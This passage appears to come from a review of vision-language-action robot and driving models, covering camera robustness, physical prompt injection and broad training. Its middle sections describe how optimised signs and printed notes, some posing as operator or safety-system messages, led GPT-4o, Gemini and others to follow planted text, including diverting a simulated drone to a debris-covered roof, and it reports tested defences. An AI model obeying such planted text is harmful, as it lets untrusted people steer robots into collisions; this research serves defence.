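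Recording demonstrations from many angles is expensive, so *InfiNoVA* (2026) generates artificial views of existing recordings. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a model to produce the same movement from two views of the same situation. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) adapts to a new camera without retraining. According to Li and colleagues, it does so by reconstructing what the original camera would see, which requires knowing where both cameras are.

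The best overall score on Fei and colleagues' benchmark has also risen, from 69.6% for the existing models they tested to 87.8% for *ΔWAM* (2026), a model that predicts how the scene will change. It succeeded in 96.2% of attempts with a changed starting pose, the condition in which most earlier models had failed. But its developers acknowledge that their method does not by itself solve the problem of moved cameras.

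### Signs that a model treats as orders

Some robots use a vision-language model only for high-level decisions. The model describes the next action in words, such as "stop", and conventional software carries it out. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that text on a sign in the camera's view can control these decisions. Unlike a forged satellite signal, the sign is real and the camera records it correctly, but the model mistakenly treats the text as a command.

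The researchers used a search program to find wording, colours and placement that worked across many images of a scene. They tested the signs on GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, both released in 2024, in three tasks: choosing a rooftop for a drone's emergency landing, finding a particular car from the air, and driving. They also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car facing an obstacle. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images that were not used in the search.

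| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so the attack's success rate overstates the sign's effect. GPT-4o performed better without signs but was easier to hijack, which the researchers attribute to its better reading of text. In one robot-car test, its explanation mentioned the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to drive on. In a flight simulator where the drone acted on the model's choices, a sign diverted it to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the model always chose the clear roof.

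The attacker in these tests knew the developers' standing instructions to the model and could try out signs on it beforehand. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler attack with 20 short messages that no program had optimised. The researchers placed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They then photographed the scene and asked three models for a plan, but the arm did not move.

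The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never changed the outcome, and neither did notes that looked like ordinary labels. Notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini. Both models were more vulnerable when the operator's command stated the sorting rule, apparently because a note could then replace that rule.

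In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note. The success rate is therefore almost exactly the share of trials in which the model mentioned the note, multiplied by the share of those in which it complied:

GPT-4o: 0.351 × 0.767 = 0.27

Gemini: 0.521 × 0.564 = 0.29

Qwen: 0.242 × 0.207 = 0.05

Gemini mentioned the notes more often than GPT-4o but complied less readily, and Qwen did less of both.

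### Defences that still let a robot read

Burbano and colleagues proposed defences without testing them. Samarakoon and colleagues tested three, with the following success rates for the attacks.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Ask the model to check its plan in a separate query | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
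| Cover all text before the model receives the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences impaired the sorting task, but that task required no reading. They might impair a robot that has to read labels, such as one that fetches medicine. No one has shown that these defences would work against signs as carefully optimised as those in the 2025 study.

Ignoring all text on the road would be dangerous. A car that did so could drive past a ramp-closure sign, as Waymo's cars did in Phoenix. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) points out that a robot's surroundings contain both genuine safety rules and instructions from people it has no reason to trust. The car therefore needs to judge whether a sign has authority over it, for example from the sign's position and whether it fits the map and the movements of other traffic.

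### Can broad training make up for poor sensing?

Developers accept these weaknesses partly because vision-language models may handle situations that no robot dataset covers. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls these models particularly promising for rare and ambiguous scenes because of their broad world knowledge. An older system that has no category for an overturned lorry may treat it as an unknown object, while a vision-language model has probably learned from pictures and descriptions of overturned lorries.

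The strongest driving evidence comes from NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a vision-language-action model that reasons in words about the causes of a situation before it plans a path. It has driven on city streets, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that only planned paths. This comparison mainly measures the benefit of reasoning, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from broad training.

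A model can also interpret a scene correctly and still choose the wrong movement. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) found that in rare situations, models often planned a path that contradicted their own stated reasoning. The reasoning was usually better than the path, and carrying out the action it described typically improved the driving. In a similar example from *SteerVLA* (2026), a small general-purpose model interpreted an unusual road scene with a construction site roughly correctly but struggled to choose the next action. A model with driving-specific training found a way around the site.

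For household robots, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports gains from training on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements. On one benchmark, the model beat the strongest earlier model by 6.0 percentage points with unfamiliar object types and by 15.2 points with unfamiliar textures. On another, it improved most on task combinations that were not in its training, although its overall success rate was only 57.4%.

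These results support the claim that broad training helps with unfamiliar scenes, but the cameras in those tests worked normally. Bagherieh and colleagues provide better evidence on poor sensing. In their simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 could still control a robot arm well after estimating the missing camera calibration itself. A VLA skips that step when it relies on a memorised conversion, but the step took extra model calls, which a car approaching an obstacle may not have time for.

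General knowledge can also make up for missing data when a scene is typical. The models in *LIBERO-VPro* usually succeeded with the target hidden because the target was where they had learned to expect it. When the researchers put something else there, the robots often reached for the wrong object, even though the cameras showed the right one.
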